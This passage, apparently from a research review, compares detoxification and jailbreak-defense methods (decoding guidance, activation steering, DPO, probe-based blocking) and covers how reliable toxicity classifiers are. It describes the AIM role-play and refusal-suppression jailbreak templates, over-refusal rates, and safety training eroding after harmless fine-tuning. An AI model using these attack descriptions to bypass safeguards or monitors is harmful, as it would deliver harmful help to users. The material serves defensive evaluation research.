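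The toxicity scores have also changed. The toxicity probability for DExperts has dropped from 0.128 to 0.021, although its unchanged perplexity suggests that the texts are the same. The new scores probably come from a later version of Perspective, and Ko and colleagues warn that scores may differ between versions. Scoring the texts again could show whether this explains the drop, but that will be possible only until Perspective closes.

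Their comparison also includes two training-time methods based on reinforcement learning. PPO had a toxicity probability of 0.044 and a perplexity of 14.3, while Quark had 0.035 and 12.5. This suggests that training can roughly match decoding-time guidance on toxicity, perhaps with better fluency, but these figures are also taken from other work.

The Llama experiments give a cleaner comparison because Ko and colleagues ran both SASA and RAD. On the non-toxic prompts, Llama-2-7B had a toxicity probability of 0.190 without control. At the highest strength, SASA reduced this to 0.021 with a perplexity of 7.6, and RAD reduced it to 0.027 with a perplexity of 6.4. The only tested SASA setting with a perplexity below 7 had a toxicity probability of 0.138. RAD therefore offered the better trade-off on non-toxic prompts unless the lowest possible toxicity was essential.

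The methods ranked slightly differently on the "challenging" part of RealToxicityPrompts, whose prompts had consistently led several older models to write toxic text. SASA lowered Llama-2's toxicity probability, the share of prompts that produce at least one toxic continuation in 25, from 0.974 to 0.447. RAD lowered it to 0.499 at a similar perplexity. Also blocking 403 offensive words reduced SASA's expected maximum toxicity from 0.426 to 0.178 but raised perplexity from 7.2 to 19.7.

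SASA worked better on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where toxicity probability fell from 0.892 to 0.171 on the challenging prompts. Ko and colleagues attribute this to instruction training, which may make toxic and harmless text easier to separate in the hidden states. Instruction training may instead give the model more harmless continuations among its likely tokens, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

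### Steering and decoding in the same test

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, reran several older methods alongside their own, TIDE. It changes the embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for the prompt's tokens, so it's closest to activation steering. TIDE needs no training and no access to the weights. It adds random noise to the embeddings, generates a continuation, and checks whether the toxicity score went up or down. After 8 or 16 such trials, it computes

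direction = average of [(score with noise − score without noise) / noise scale × noise]

and moves the embeddings a small step the opposite way. Suppose the original continuation scores 0.8, one noise pattern gives 0.5, and another gives 0.9. TIDE moves the embeddings toward the first pattern and, by a third as much, away from the second. It repeats this until the score falls below 0.5. The altered vectors still decode to the original prompt.

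All methods in the table ran on GPT-2 Large with the challenging prompts, three continuations per prompt and the same model to measure perplexity. Strength settings are in parentheses.

| Method | Kind of control | Toxicity probability | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | – | 0.639 | 0.591 | 4.1 |
| DExperts | Decoding | 0.562 | 0.527 | 4.2 |
| SASA (100) | Decoding | 0.621 | 0.579 | 4.2 |
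| GeDi | Decoding | 0.250 | 0.297 | 7.5 |
| RAD (50) | Decoding | 0.120 | 0.209 | 5.5 |
| RAD (100) | Decoding | 0.046 | 0.134 | 7.2 |
| Toxification Reversal | Steering | 0.321 | 0.334 | 6.6 |
| DeStein | Steering | 0.062 | 0.116 | 8.7 |
| TIDE | Input embeddings | 0.003 | 0.156 | 5.5 |

This is the fairest of these comparisons between steering and decoding, and neither kind of method is clearly better. DeStein reached similar toxicity to RAD at a strength of 100, but RAD was somewhat more fluent. Toxification Reversal did worse on every measure than RAD at a strength of 50.

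TIDE's toxicity probability of 0.003 overstates its performance, because the method keeps adjusting the prompt until the Perspective score falls below 0.5, the same threshold used to calculate toxicity probability. Expected maximum toxicity is more informative, and both DeStein and the stronger RAD setting did better on it, though at higher perplexity. At similar perplexity, TIDE still did better when Saglam and Kalogerias scored the output with a different classifier, Detoxify. Its main drawback is speed, as it takes roughly 9 seconds compared with 1 for RAD.

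SASA barely worked in this test, although it had been among the best in its own paper. Saglam and Kalogerias attribute this to their low temperature of 0.1, which makes the most likely token almost certain to be chosen. For example, a toxic token whose logit is 1 higher than its only rival's has a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1. A temperature of 0.1 widens the gap to 10 and raises the probability to 99.995%. If a method then subtracts 3 from the toxic token's scaled logit, its probability falls to 12% at a temperature of 1 but only to 99.9% at 0.1. The same effect may explain why DExperts did so poorly. Low temperatures are common in practice, so results at a temperature of 1 may overstate how well such methods work in products.

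### When lower toxicity means broken output

A model that produces gibberish also gets a low toxicity score. Fernández Burda, Aranguri and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models*, give an example from biology, where "toxic" means poisonous. They fine-tuned ProGen2, a model that generates protein sequences, on proteins from four groups of animals. This raised the share of sequences that a classifier predicted to be toxic from almost zero to between 10% and 65%.

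They then compared steering with a logit-based method that works like DExperts. The fine-tuned model serves as both the base model and the expert, and a version trained further on toxic proteins serves as the anti-expert. The logit-based method lowered the predicted toxicity rate by 8 to 30 percentage points, depending on the group. The proteins stayed about as similar to natural ones as before, and their predicted ability to fold dropped clearly in only one group.

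Difference-in-means steering at every layer also lowered predicted toxicity, but it did so whether Fernández Burda and colleagues added the toxic direction or removed it. Adding it should have made the proteins more toxic. The output also became less like natural proteins and less likely to fold, so the steering was probably disrupting generation in general. Adding and removing the direction had opposite effects only in the last two layers.

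The comparison somewhat favored the logit-based method because it had a whole fine-tuned model as its source of contrast and a separately tuned strength for each animal group. All the toxicity results came from classifiers, not laboratory tests. Proteins are also different enough from sentences that the result is weak evidence about which method is better for text. But the same check is easy to apply to text. If a steering vector really controls toxicity, reversing it should make the text more toxic.

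### Ordinary prompts and short continuations

Automatic tests can show which method reduces toxic wording with the least loss of fluency, provided every method uses the same prompts, sampling settings and scoring models. Such tests give good evidence that both decoding-time guidance and steering can work, but no consistent evidence that either is better. Too few direct comparisons include training-time control to rank it. None of them includes REPO, which greatly reduced toxicity in GPT-2 small with almost no increase in perplexity. The tests also don't measure whether people agree with the scores, a question Welbl and colleagues examined for data filtering and PPLM.

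Most of the prompts are the openings of ordinary web sentences. Even the challenging ones just happened to draw toxic text from older models, and nobody optimized them against the method under test. One partial exception is AttaQ, a set of questions designed to draw out harmful answers. Ko and colleagues used SASA to lower Llama-2's toxicity probability on AttaQ from 0.379 to 0.018. But a toxicity score measures only the wording of the answers, not whether they would help someone do harm.

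The continuations are also short, usually 20 to 32 tokens, while a chatbot's answer may run to hundreds. In 2021, about 0.55% of DExperts' 20-token continuations were toxic. If that rate held throughout a 500-token answer, which contains 25 stretches of that length, the chance of at least one toxic stretch would be about 13%.

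## Human ratings and the reliability of toxicity scores

Most toxicity results depend on Perspective API or a similar classifier, so they are only as reliable as that classifier. In 2021 Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind had people read the output of detoxified models. The raters agreed that detoxification worked, but after strong detoxification they disagreed with most of the high toxicity scores that remained.

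### The DeepMind study of 2021

Welbl and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages, and reduced its toxicity in three ways. First, they removed every training document that Perspective scored above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left only 22% of the documents. Content moderators would normally use 0.7 to 0.9. Second, they filtered the output with a separate classifier built on Google's BERT model. They generated up to four continuations and returned the first that scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. Third, they used PPLM, which alters hidden states during generation. They didn't test preference training or a fixed steering vector.

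The table gives the toxicity probability for each method.

| Method | Nontoxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Strictest training-data filter | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Output filter | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| PPLM | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The output filter beat the strictest data filter without retraining the language model, while PPLM had little effect on toxic prompts. If all continuations of nontoxic prompts were equally likely to be toxic, the combination would have cut the toxic share from about 2.3% to 0.04%.

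The standard test stops after 20 tokens, which can leave too little context to judge. It can also cut a longer word down to "ass" and so trigger the classifier by accident. Welbl and colleagues repeated the test with up to 100 tokens, ending at a complete sentence, and found a similar overall pattern. They used these longer texts for the human ratings.

### Where raters and the classifier parted

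Welbl and colleagues prepared 300 texts for each combination of methods, and at least three people from a pool of 49 rated each text. The raters judged only what the continuation added. If a prompt insulted a people and the continuation praised their folk songs, raters were supposed to answer "not toxic". Detoxified models rarely produce text with high toxicity scores, so Welbl and colleagues included more of it and weighted the ratings to correct for this.

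On average, human ratings agreed with Perspective scores. Raters judged the output less toxic with every method, and methods with lower average Perspective scores generally had lower average human toxicity ratings too. Raters also found the text about as grammatical and comprehensible as before, though the researchers had first removed PPLM's most repetitive output.

The disagreement was over texts that Perspective scored above 0.75. Raters considered far fewer of these toxic than the scores implied, and the gap grew as detoxification got stronger. After the strongest measures, most were false positives, including a description of a Belgian-style beer (0.90) and an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons (0.95). The evidence for the strongest detoxification is limited, because combining all three methods left only three texts in this range.

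A classifier can produce this pattern without getting worse. Suppose it flags 80% of toxic texts and 0.1% of harmless ones. If 2% of a model's texts are toxic, 100,000 texts will yield 1,600 correct flags and 98 false ones. If detoxification lowers the toxic share to 0.02%, the same number of texts will yield 16 correct flags and about 100 false ones. The share of correct flags drops from 94% to 14%.

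The false alarms also followed a pattern. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the original model's continuations and in 4.1% of those that Perspective scored above 0.5. After the strictest data filter, it appeared in 30.2% of the continuations above 0.5. One of the researchers read 50 continuations as a rough check and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

Human ratings of toxicity vary from rater to rater. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.48, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The instructions didn't make clear how to treat sarcasm, quoted insults and neutral reports of crimes. About 62% of raters said at some point that the work affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic text.

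### What the data filter cost

The strictest data filter raised the model's prediction loss to roughly that of an unfiltered model a third of its size. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting words from long passages, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%, below the smaller model's 41.9%. Much of the rise in loss was on toxic documents, where perplexity rose from about 14 to 34, which is arguably the purpose of the filter. But perplexity also rose by about 19% on the documents least likely to be toxic.

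Filtering worsened the model's predictions more for some groups than for others. The original model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered models did worse on those about women. Among the ethnic groups tested, loss rose most on text about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best. Filtering also worsened predictions more for tweets in African-American English than for those in White-Aligned English, the researchers' term for the variety associated with white Americans.

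Perspective scored 27.9% of the African-American English tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the White-Aligned English tweets. When Welbl and colleagues used the tweets as prompts for the filtered model, toxicity probability was 0.22 for African-American English and 0.14 for White-Aligned English. Human raters saw no such gap, giving average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, with standard errors about as large as the scores.

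A small change in loss doesn't show that a method is fair, as Welbl and colleagues prove for output filters. If a filter accepts even the texts it dislikes with some minimum probability, then

increase in loss per token ≤ −ln(minimum probability) / number of tokens

A system with a filter that accepts only one in 100 million texts about women would almost never write about them. Yet its loss on a 500-token text would rise by at most 18.4 / 500, or only about 0.04 per token.

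### Dialect under four methods

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) compared four detoxification methods on GPT-2 medium: clean-text training, PPLM, GeDi and an output filter that kept the least toxic of ten continuations. PPLM raised perplexity 2.1-fold on nontoxic tweets in White-Aligned English and 4.3-fold on nontoxic tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

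GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African-American English as on versions of the same tweets in White-Aligned English. Under strong GeDi guidance, the ratio rose to nearly 400. That number probably exaggerates the practical harm, since perplexity becomes very large whenever a method pushes the probability of a few words close to zero. At GeDi's default strength, perplexity was almost infinite.

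The human ratings are easier to interpret. Xu and colleagues took 50 prompts in each dialect, had the models continue each one by 30 tokens, and asked three crowdworkers per example to choose between GPT-2's continuation and a detoxified one. All four methods made the text less toxic. More than 80% of raters found GeDi's text less relevant to the prompt than GPT-2's, and only training on clean text did not make the text less fluent. Quality was consistently lower on prompts in African-American English, where every method tended to change the subject.

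The raters in the DeepMind study noticed almost no loss of quality. They labeled texts one at a time, while Xu and colleagues' raters compared two side by side, and side-by-side comparison probably reveals smaller differences. The DeepMind study also didn't include GeDi, the method that strayed furthest from the topic.

Xu and colleagues attribute the bias to the labels. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse, and a lot of real abuse mentions minorities, so a model trained on the labels learns to associate both the dialect and mentions of minorities with toxicity. Training on only clean text then makes the dialect rarer in the training data, and a discriminator steers the output away from it. Some of the general loss of quality occurs because the methods learned from online comments but were tested on tweets.

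Preference training can inherit a similar bias from its reward model. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on pairs of responses and on the same pairs translated by rule into African-American English. Accuracy at picking the preferred response was 4 percentage points lower on the translated pairs on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In one case, a reward model scored refusing to answer "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" above revealing the PIN, but reversed that ranking when the question was in African-American English.

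But the translations may just have sounded odd, as speakers of the dialect rated text from one of the translation tools only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. On pairs written by people, 11 of the 17 models scored the African-American English version slightly higher on average. Mire and colleagues therefore give good evidence that reward models handle unfamiliar wording worse, and weaker evidence that they penalize the dialect as people use it.

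### Optimizing against the yardstick

In the invented example above, 16 of the 116 texts flagged after detoxification were toxic. A developer who kept training to lower the number of flags could remove at most those 16 toxic texts. Any further drop in flags would come from avoiding harmless text that the classifier misreads, such as a mention of gay people. If the same classifier grades the result, the whole drop will look like improvement. If the classifier misses politely worded hostility, training won't remove it and the test won't detect it.

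This overlap is common. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective and found 29 that used it to filter training data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. A model trained on data filtered by Perspective inherits the classifier's errors and then scores well on Perspective because of them. The DeepMind study had this problem with its data filter but avoided it with its output filter by using a different classifier.

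Their correlations between classifier scores and human ratings show that using the same classifier to filter and to score can't be the whole explanation. After the strictest data filter, which used Perspective, Perspective's correlation fell from 0.49 to 0.30 and the BERT classifier's only from 0.59 to 0.54. But after the output filter, which used BERT, BERT's correlation was 0.62 and Perspective's was 0.35, the opposite of what one would expect. With all three methods together, Perspective's correlation was back at 0.49. Some of the variation may be noise, since there were 300 texts per setting.

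Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, tested the problem more directly. They used DPO to make Gemma-3-1B less toxic. In one version, a text classifier chose the preferred and rejected responses. In others, one or ten probes on the model's activations chose them. The same text classifier labeled 23% of responses toxic before training, 11% after training on its own choices, and 14% to 15% after training on the probes' choices.

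The model trained on the classifier's choices did best, as one would expect, but by only three or four responses on 100 test prompts. Wehner and Fritz then trained new probes to test whether toxicity was still detectable in the activations, measured by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random toxic response above a random harmless one. AUC was 0.77 after training on the classifier's choices and 0.93 or higher after training on the probes' choices, the reverse of what they had expected. Optimizing against a probe therefore did not stop new probes from detecting toxicity. But they ran each version only once, and the probes were trained on the text classifier's labels, so none of the measurements was fully independent.

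A simple precaution is to also score the output with classifiers that weren't used in training. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) trained GPT-Neo-2.7B with several versions of reinforcement learning and scored the resulting text with the reward model and three other classifiers. The same versions were well ahead on all four, so it is unlikely that they had only learned to score well on the reward model. But two of the other three classifiers were trained on the same Jigsaw comment data, so they may make the same mistakes.

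### Perspective's drifting scores

Jigsaw retrained Perspective over the years without giving researchers a version number or a way to call an older model. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring old text. The number of prompts in RealToxicityPrompts that counted as toxic fell from 21,744 originally to 11,676 in February 2023. Of the 25,000 full sentences originally in the most toxic quarter of the scale, about 5,200 remained there.

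Many of the score changes were corrections. The toxicity score for "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for a sentence with an obvious obscenity rose from 0.11 to 0.89. The newer scores are therefore probably more accurate, but researchers can't compare them with the old ones.

Some researchers have nonetheless compared toxicity scores computed at different times. HELM, a public benchmark, added models over several months and kept each one's original score. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs from all 37 models, the share of toxic output changed for 13 models and 24 changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd. Another paper compared UDDIA, a method applied during generation, with baseline figures copied from the DExperts paper. Rescoring UDDIA a few months later lowered its expected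 maximum toxicity from 33.2% to 23.6%.

The drift also affects which prompts count as toxic. Researchers usually keep the 2020 labels, so their "toxic" group includes thousands of prompts that newer versions of Perspective score as non-toxic. This makes models look safer on toxic prompts than they would with up-to-date labels.

The 2021 rankings changed little when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the published text. GPT-2, PPLM, GeDi and DExperts kept roughly the same relative positions, while clean-text training looked somewhat better than before. Comparisons are therefore still useful within one experiment scored at one time, but not when they mix scores from different years.

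### After Perspective closes

Pozzobon and colleagues' main advice was to rescore all text before comparing methods. This will be impossible with Perspective after December 31, 2026, because Jigsaw is closing the service. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate toxicity tool, and it offers no help with moving to another service. Researchers were still using Perspective in February 2026, when Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues evaluated REPO with it. After the closure, nobody will be able to add a new method to their comparison on the same scale.

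Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts. They collected the scores between May and August 2026. Researchers can't use the archive to score new output, but they can run a new classifier on the same texts and see where its scores differ from Perspective's.

No replacement for Perspective solves every problem. Detoxify, the most widely used open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's data and tends to treat swearing as toxic whatever its intent. OpenAI's moderation service can change without notice, as Perspective did. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma have public weights but take a written definition of harm as input, so two studies can use the same model and measure different things if their definitions differ.

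General-purpose language models can also score toxicity. In *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of immigration debates on X, scores from GPT-4.1-nano correlated at 0.77 with human ratings, and a small Gemma model reached 0.72 at about a tenth of the price. In *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025), which covered nine languages, a dedicated toxicity classifier beat all the language-model judges only in Chinese and matched human ratings poorly in the other languages. These results favor language models as judges, but their scores are reproducible only if researchers publish the exact model version and instructions.

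Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with public weights. For the longer term, they want an independent tool, separate from the models it evaluates, with fixed versions and a stated definition of toxicity. Its score should reflect how many people would call a text toxic, which would make disagreement among raters visible. They propose that academic associations set up a permanent group to oversee the tool.

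New comparisons can include older experiments if researchers released the generated text, because a new classifier can then score every method's output. If only the scores are available, someone would have to run the methods again.

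## Side-by-side trials on harmful requests

Most tests of compliance with harmful requests compare a new method only with others of the same kind, but two trials from late 2026 compared different kinds. One compared DPO, a form of preference training, with activation steering, and the other compared decoding-time guidance with activation steering. DPO gave by far the best protection in its trial, though much of that protection disappeared after the model was fine-tuned on harmless data.

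### DPO against three steering methods

Guan and colleagues tested the methods on three open-weight chat models: Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Every method used the same 5,406 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, each with a prompt, a safe response and an unsafe one. DPO treated the safe response as preferred and the unsafe one as rejected. The three steering methods used the models' activations on these responses. One added a difference-in-means vector, and another added the direction found by a linear probe, as ITI does. The third, a version of the flow-based method FLAS, learned to move activations on unsafe responses toward those on safe ones.

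The test consisted of 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, wrapped in two published jailbreak templates. One, AIM, has the model play an amoral character who answers everything. The other, refusal suppression, forbids the usual wording of a refusal, such as an apology. The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 judged whether each answer gave usable help. One of the researchers labeled 624 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the labels matched the verdicts on 98.6% of them.

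The table gives averages over the three models. Over-refusal is the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused.

| Method | Attack success, AIM | Attack success, refusal suppression | Over-refusal | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added control | 41.1% | 28.8% | 20.5% | 65.9% |
| DPO | 2.7% | 1.7% | 27.7% | 65.3% |
| Flow-based steering | 30.8% | 19.8% | 28.1% | 61.6% |
| Difference in means | 40.7% | 29.1% | 21.7% | 66.3% |
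| Probe direction | 40.9% | 28.9% | 20.3% | 65.7% |

DPO stopped more than 90% of the attacks that had worked before. Flow-based steering stopped between a quarter and a third of them, caused about as much over-refusal as DPO, and lowered MMLU scores more than DPO did. The two simpler steering methods had almost no effect.

Most of the side effects appeared in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its over-refusal rose from 47.6% to 69.2% with DPO and to 63.2% with flow-based steering, which also lowered its MMLU score from 57.6% to 43.2%. On Llama, DPO reduced the success rate of both attacks to zero, while over-refusal fell slightly, from 10.8% to 8.8%. The average score on HumanEval, the programming test, dropped from 74.7% to 71.3% with DPO. But each model's HumanEval score is a multiple of 2%, which suggests 50 problems per model, so the drop would be 5 problems out of 150.

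Guan and colleagues also trained controls on one kind of harm at a time. With DPO on Llama, compliance with cybercrime requests fell from 61.2% to 42.3% after training on cybercrime examples, and to 24.9% after training on physical harm examples. The smaller number of cybercrime examples (787, compared with 1,500 for physical harm) may explain part of the difference. The large drop after training on physical harm strongly suggests that DPO teaches models to refuse requests on subjects beyond those in its examples.

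### Whether the settings favored DPO

A steering method can fail because it was applied at the wrong layer or too weakly. Guan and colleagues tried four layers per model and kept the best, but they fixed the strength in advance, using a steering vector of length 1 for the two simpler methods. They later tested strengths up to 4 on more layers, using a mix of three jailbreak conditions.

On Qwen2.5-14B, none of these settings lowered attack success by more than about one percentage point. The push may still have been too small, since activations can be many times longer than 4. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the best setting reduced attack success from 60.6% to 51.4%. On Llama, a strong push increased attack success, from 38.8% to 61.8% at one layer with a difference-in-means vector. This may be because many safe responses in the training data answer the prompt harmlessly instead of refusing, so the vector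 also encodes a willingness to answer.

Flow-based steering would probably have done better in the main trial at a higher strength. On Qwen2.5-14B, the strength used in that trial lowered attack success from 32.0% to 26.3% at the best layer, while about twice that strength lowered it to 17.2%. Over-refusal was 4% at the higher strength, compared with 3% without steering. These figures come from a version of the method trained on only 256 pairs. Still, 17.2% was the lowest rate reported for flow-based steering at any setting on any model, while DPO's highest rate in the main trial was 6.7%.

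### How much safety data each method needs

Steering is reputed to need few examples. Guan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with refusal suppression, which succeeded 34.9% of the time without added control.

| Training pairs | Attack success, DPO | Attack success, flow-based steering |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.9% | 31.8% |
| 200 | 33.5% | 27.4% |
| 500 | 28.8% | 27.6% |
| 1,000 | 24.0% | 26.3% |
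| 2,000 | 12.8% | 26.9% |
| 5,406 | 0.3% | 25.6% |

Flow-based steering was ahead of DPO with up to 500 pairs and then stopped improving. Part of its early lead may come from the training schedule. DPO processed 256 pairs per update and made two passes through the data, so with 200 pairs it made only about two updates. Flow-based steering used much smaller batches and ten passes, which gave it at least 250 updates. A developer with 200 examples would probably choose smaller batches for DPO, and nobody has shown that steering would still do better in that case.

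DPO worked better with fewer pairs that had a clearer contrast. The full PKU-SafeRLHF training set has 63,094 pairs, including many in which both responses are safe or both are unsafe. Training on all of them left attack success at 9.9%, compared with 0.3% after training on only the 5,406 pairs with a clear contrast. This fits the earlier finding that DPO can fail when the preferred and rejected responses are too similar.

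### After harmless fine-tuning

Guan and colleagues trained the models on 20,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca-Cleaned dataset to imitate a customer fine-tuning a model for business use. They didn't repeat DPO afterward, and they reused the old steering methods without recomputing them for the new weights.

| Method | AIM, before → after | Refusal suppression, before → after | Over-refusal, before → after |
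|---|---|---|---|
| No added control | 41.1% → 73.5% | 28.8% → 39.4% | 20.5% → 16.9% |
| DPO | 2.7% → 43.6% | 1.7% → 14.9% | 27.7% → 17.5% |
| Flow-based steering | 30.8% → 60.2% | 19.8% → 35.8% | 28.1% → 30.8% |

After the fine-tuning, DPO lost much of its protection but still did better than the alternatives. The models without added control also became much easier to attack, so the fine-tuning weakened their developers' original safety training too. The quick return of harmful compliance suggests that DPO had suppressed it without removing it, much as relearning can reveal knowledge that unlearning left in place.

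The loss varied widely between models. After fine-tuning, the AIM jailbreak succeeded 2.9% of the time against the DPO-trained Llama and 86.9% against the DPO-trained Qwen2.5-14B. A test with only plain requests would have missed most of this, because without a jailbreak template the fine-tuned DPO models complied with an average of 3.6% of harmful requests.

Steering was no more dependable. With flow-based steering at layer 16 on Llama, AIM's attack success fell slightly after fine-tuning, from 15.3% to 9.9%. Layer 8 would have looked like the better choice before fine-tuning, when attack success there was 7.7%, but it rose to 71.2% afterward.

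Some evidence suggests that a steering vector can still work after the model's weights change. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) took an honesty vector from an aligned model and applied it to a version later made dishonest by fine-tuning on poisoned data. The vector raised that version's honesty score from 46.2% to 79.4%. Honesty isn't the same as refusing harmful requests, though, and the results on Llama show that steering's effect can depend heavily on the layer.

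One apparent advantage of flow-based steering needs checking because it may come from a reporting error. With steering, Qwen2.5-1.5B's scores on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval are identical to three decimal places before and after fine-tuning, which is unlikely after that much training. Without steering, its GSM8K score fell from 61.5% to 41.0%.

### Blocking harmful answers with a probe

Guan and colleagues also tried leaving the weakened model alone and checking its finished answers. Their probe scores the activation at each token, averages the scores over every stretch of 16 tokens and takes the highest average. If that average exceeds a threshold, the system replaces the answer with a standard refusal.

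On the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B with DPO, blocking reduced average attack success across the two templates from 50.0% to 4.2%, while over-refusal rose only from 10.8% to 12.4%. Asking the model to make flagged answers safe by rewriting them worked equally well. On the flow-steered version, blocking reduced attack success from 63.9% to 5.6%.

The usual argument for probes is that they add little computation. A probe attached to the model that writes the answer reuses activations the model has already computed. Guan and colleagues estimate that Qwen3Guard, a separate classifier that reads the text, needs about 760,000 times as much extra computation. In their blocking experiment, however, the probe read the activations of a separate model, Qwen2.5-32B, so every finished exchange had to pass through a model more than twice the size of the one the probe was protecting.

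Blocking did not depend on access to activations either. On the DPO-trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, both the probe and Qwen3Guard reduced AIM's success rate from 18.5% to 2.2%. Refusal suppression succeeded 1.6% of the time with Qwen3Guard and 3.5% with the probe. The benefit came from checking answers before showing them, as with the output filter that Welbl and colleagues tested for toxicity. The thresholds came from answers to the same two jailbreak templates, so an unfamiliar attack might get past either monitor more often.

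### Decoding-time guidance against steering

In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two decoding methods, five steering methods and their own method, also called TERM. They tested the instruction-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They used seven families of attack, including role-play, ciphers, other languages, nested stories and prompts optimized by computer. GPT-4o judged the answers.

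Both decoding methods run the model on two versions of the prompt and contrast the resulting probabilities, much as PREADD does. ROSE adds an instruction to behave badly to one version, then makes the tokens that this instruction favors less likely. Self-CD compares the probabilities with and without an emphasis on safety. Self-CD is meant to reduce over-refusal, so ROSE is the only decoding method here designed to stop attacks.

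The table gives average attack success for each model, followed by over-refusal averaged over the three models. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the controlled model's answer to the original's on ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, so 50% means equal quality.

| Method | Kind | Llama | Qwen | Gemma | Over-refusal | Preferred answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | – | 61.9% | 58.6% | 69.7% | 8.1% | 50% |
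| ROSE | Decoding | 20.1% | 55.0% | 49.1% | 10.3% | 1–3% |
| Self-CD | Decoding | 45.0% | 62.4% | 68.4% | 8.3% | 1–2% |
| Jailbreak Antidote | Steering | 23.4% | 30.4% | 58.4% | 10.7% | 43–47% |
| Surgical | Steering | 24.3% | 60.0% | 21.0% | 10.6% | 39–49% |
| InferAligner | Steering | 28.1% | 34.1% | 29.3% | 17.2% | 47–48% |
| CAST | Steering | 36.6% | 58.0% | 65.9% | 9.2% | 38–50% |
| AdaSteer | Steering | 8.1% | 8.3% | 14.1% | 6.1% | 48–50% |
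| TERM (own method) | Steering | 3.0% | 1.6% | 10.7% | 2.9% | 49–52% |

ROSE was better than four of the five older steering methods on Llama but did little on Qwen. The steering methods' results also varied from model to model. Surgical reduced attack success to 21.0% on Gemma but did not help on Qwen. Only AdaSteer and TERM worked well on all three models.

AdaSteer's advantage is that it adjusts its steering to each prompt. It measures where the prompt's activation lies along two directions, one linked to refusal and one to harmfulness, and uses these positions to set how strongly it pushes the model toward refusing and toward complying. In a test on Llama in *AdaSteer* (2025), removing the push toward complying left attack success at about 8% but raised the share of harmless prompts that the model failed to answer fully from 2% to 26%.

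Decoding and steering differed most clearly in the quality of ordinary answers. Judges almost never preferred an answer produced with ROSE or Self-CD. Over-refusal can't explain this, because both methods refused about as few harmless prompts as the other defenses. The guidance may have been too strong. The trial included only two decoding methods and no discriminator, so it can't show that decoding-time guidance generally ruins answers.

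Dang and colleagues' attack results for all seven older methods are identical to those in *AdaSteer*, published more than a year earlier. New runs with a GPT-4o judge would almost certainly have produced some differences, so they probably reused the old figures, although they describe the test conditions as matched. The older methods can still be compared with one another, though AdaSteer's developers ran that experiment and had an interest in the outcome. Comparisons between these methods and TERM are less certain.

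### How TERM works and what it costs

TERM changes activations without a steering vector. It measures how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens and compares this with the spread at the end of the prompt. If attention stays more diffuse than it was there, a control signal between 0 and 1 builds up. TERM then rescales what one layer adds to the most recent activations:

new h = old h + scale × layer's update, where scale = 1 − 9 × signal, but never below −1

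With a signal of 0.05, the layer adds 55% of its usual update. With a signal of 0.25, the formula gives −1.25, so the limit applies and the layer subtracts its full update instead of adding it. When Dang and colleagues allowed TERM to shrink the update but not reverse it, attack success on Llama rose from 3.0% to 58.3%. When they removed the comparison with the prompt, over-refusal on harmless requests rose from 1.4% to 77.8%.

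TERM lowered GSM8K accuracy by 2.7 points on Llama, 3.8 on Qwen and 0.1 on Gemma, and changed MMLU accuracy by less than one point. Dang and colleagues didn't run these two tests on the other methods. On Llama, TERM generated 45 tokens per second, 94% of the original speed. CAST and InferAligner were about as fast, while Surgical, ROSE and Self-CD were slower. ROSE and Self-CD run the model a second time for every token.

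The main results are probably somewhat optimistic. Dang and colleagues tested different layers, window sizes and strengths on Llama using some of the same attacks, and the settings they adopted best balanced safety and over-refusal in those tests. TERM also helped some other models much less. On Qwen3-8B, attack success fell from 33.3% to 31.6%. On Qwen3-14B, it fell from 27.3% to 20.9%, while over-refusal rose from 2.9% to 7.4%.

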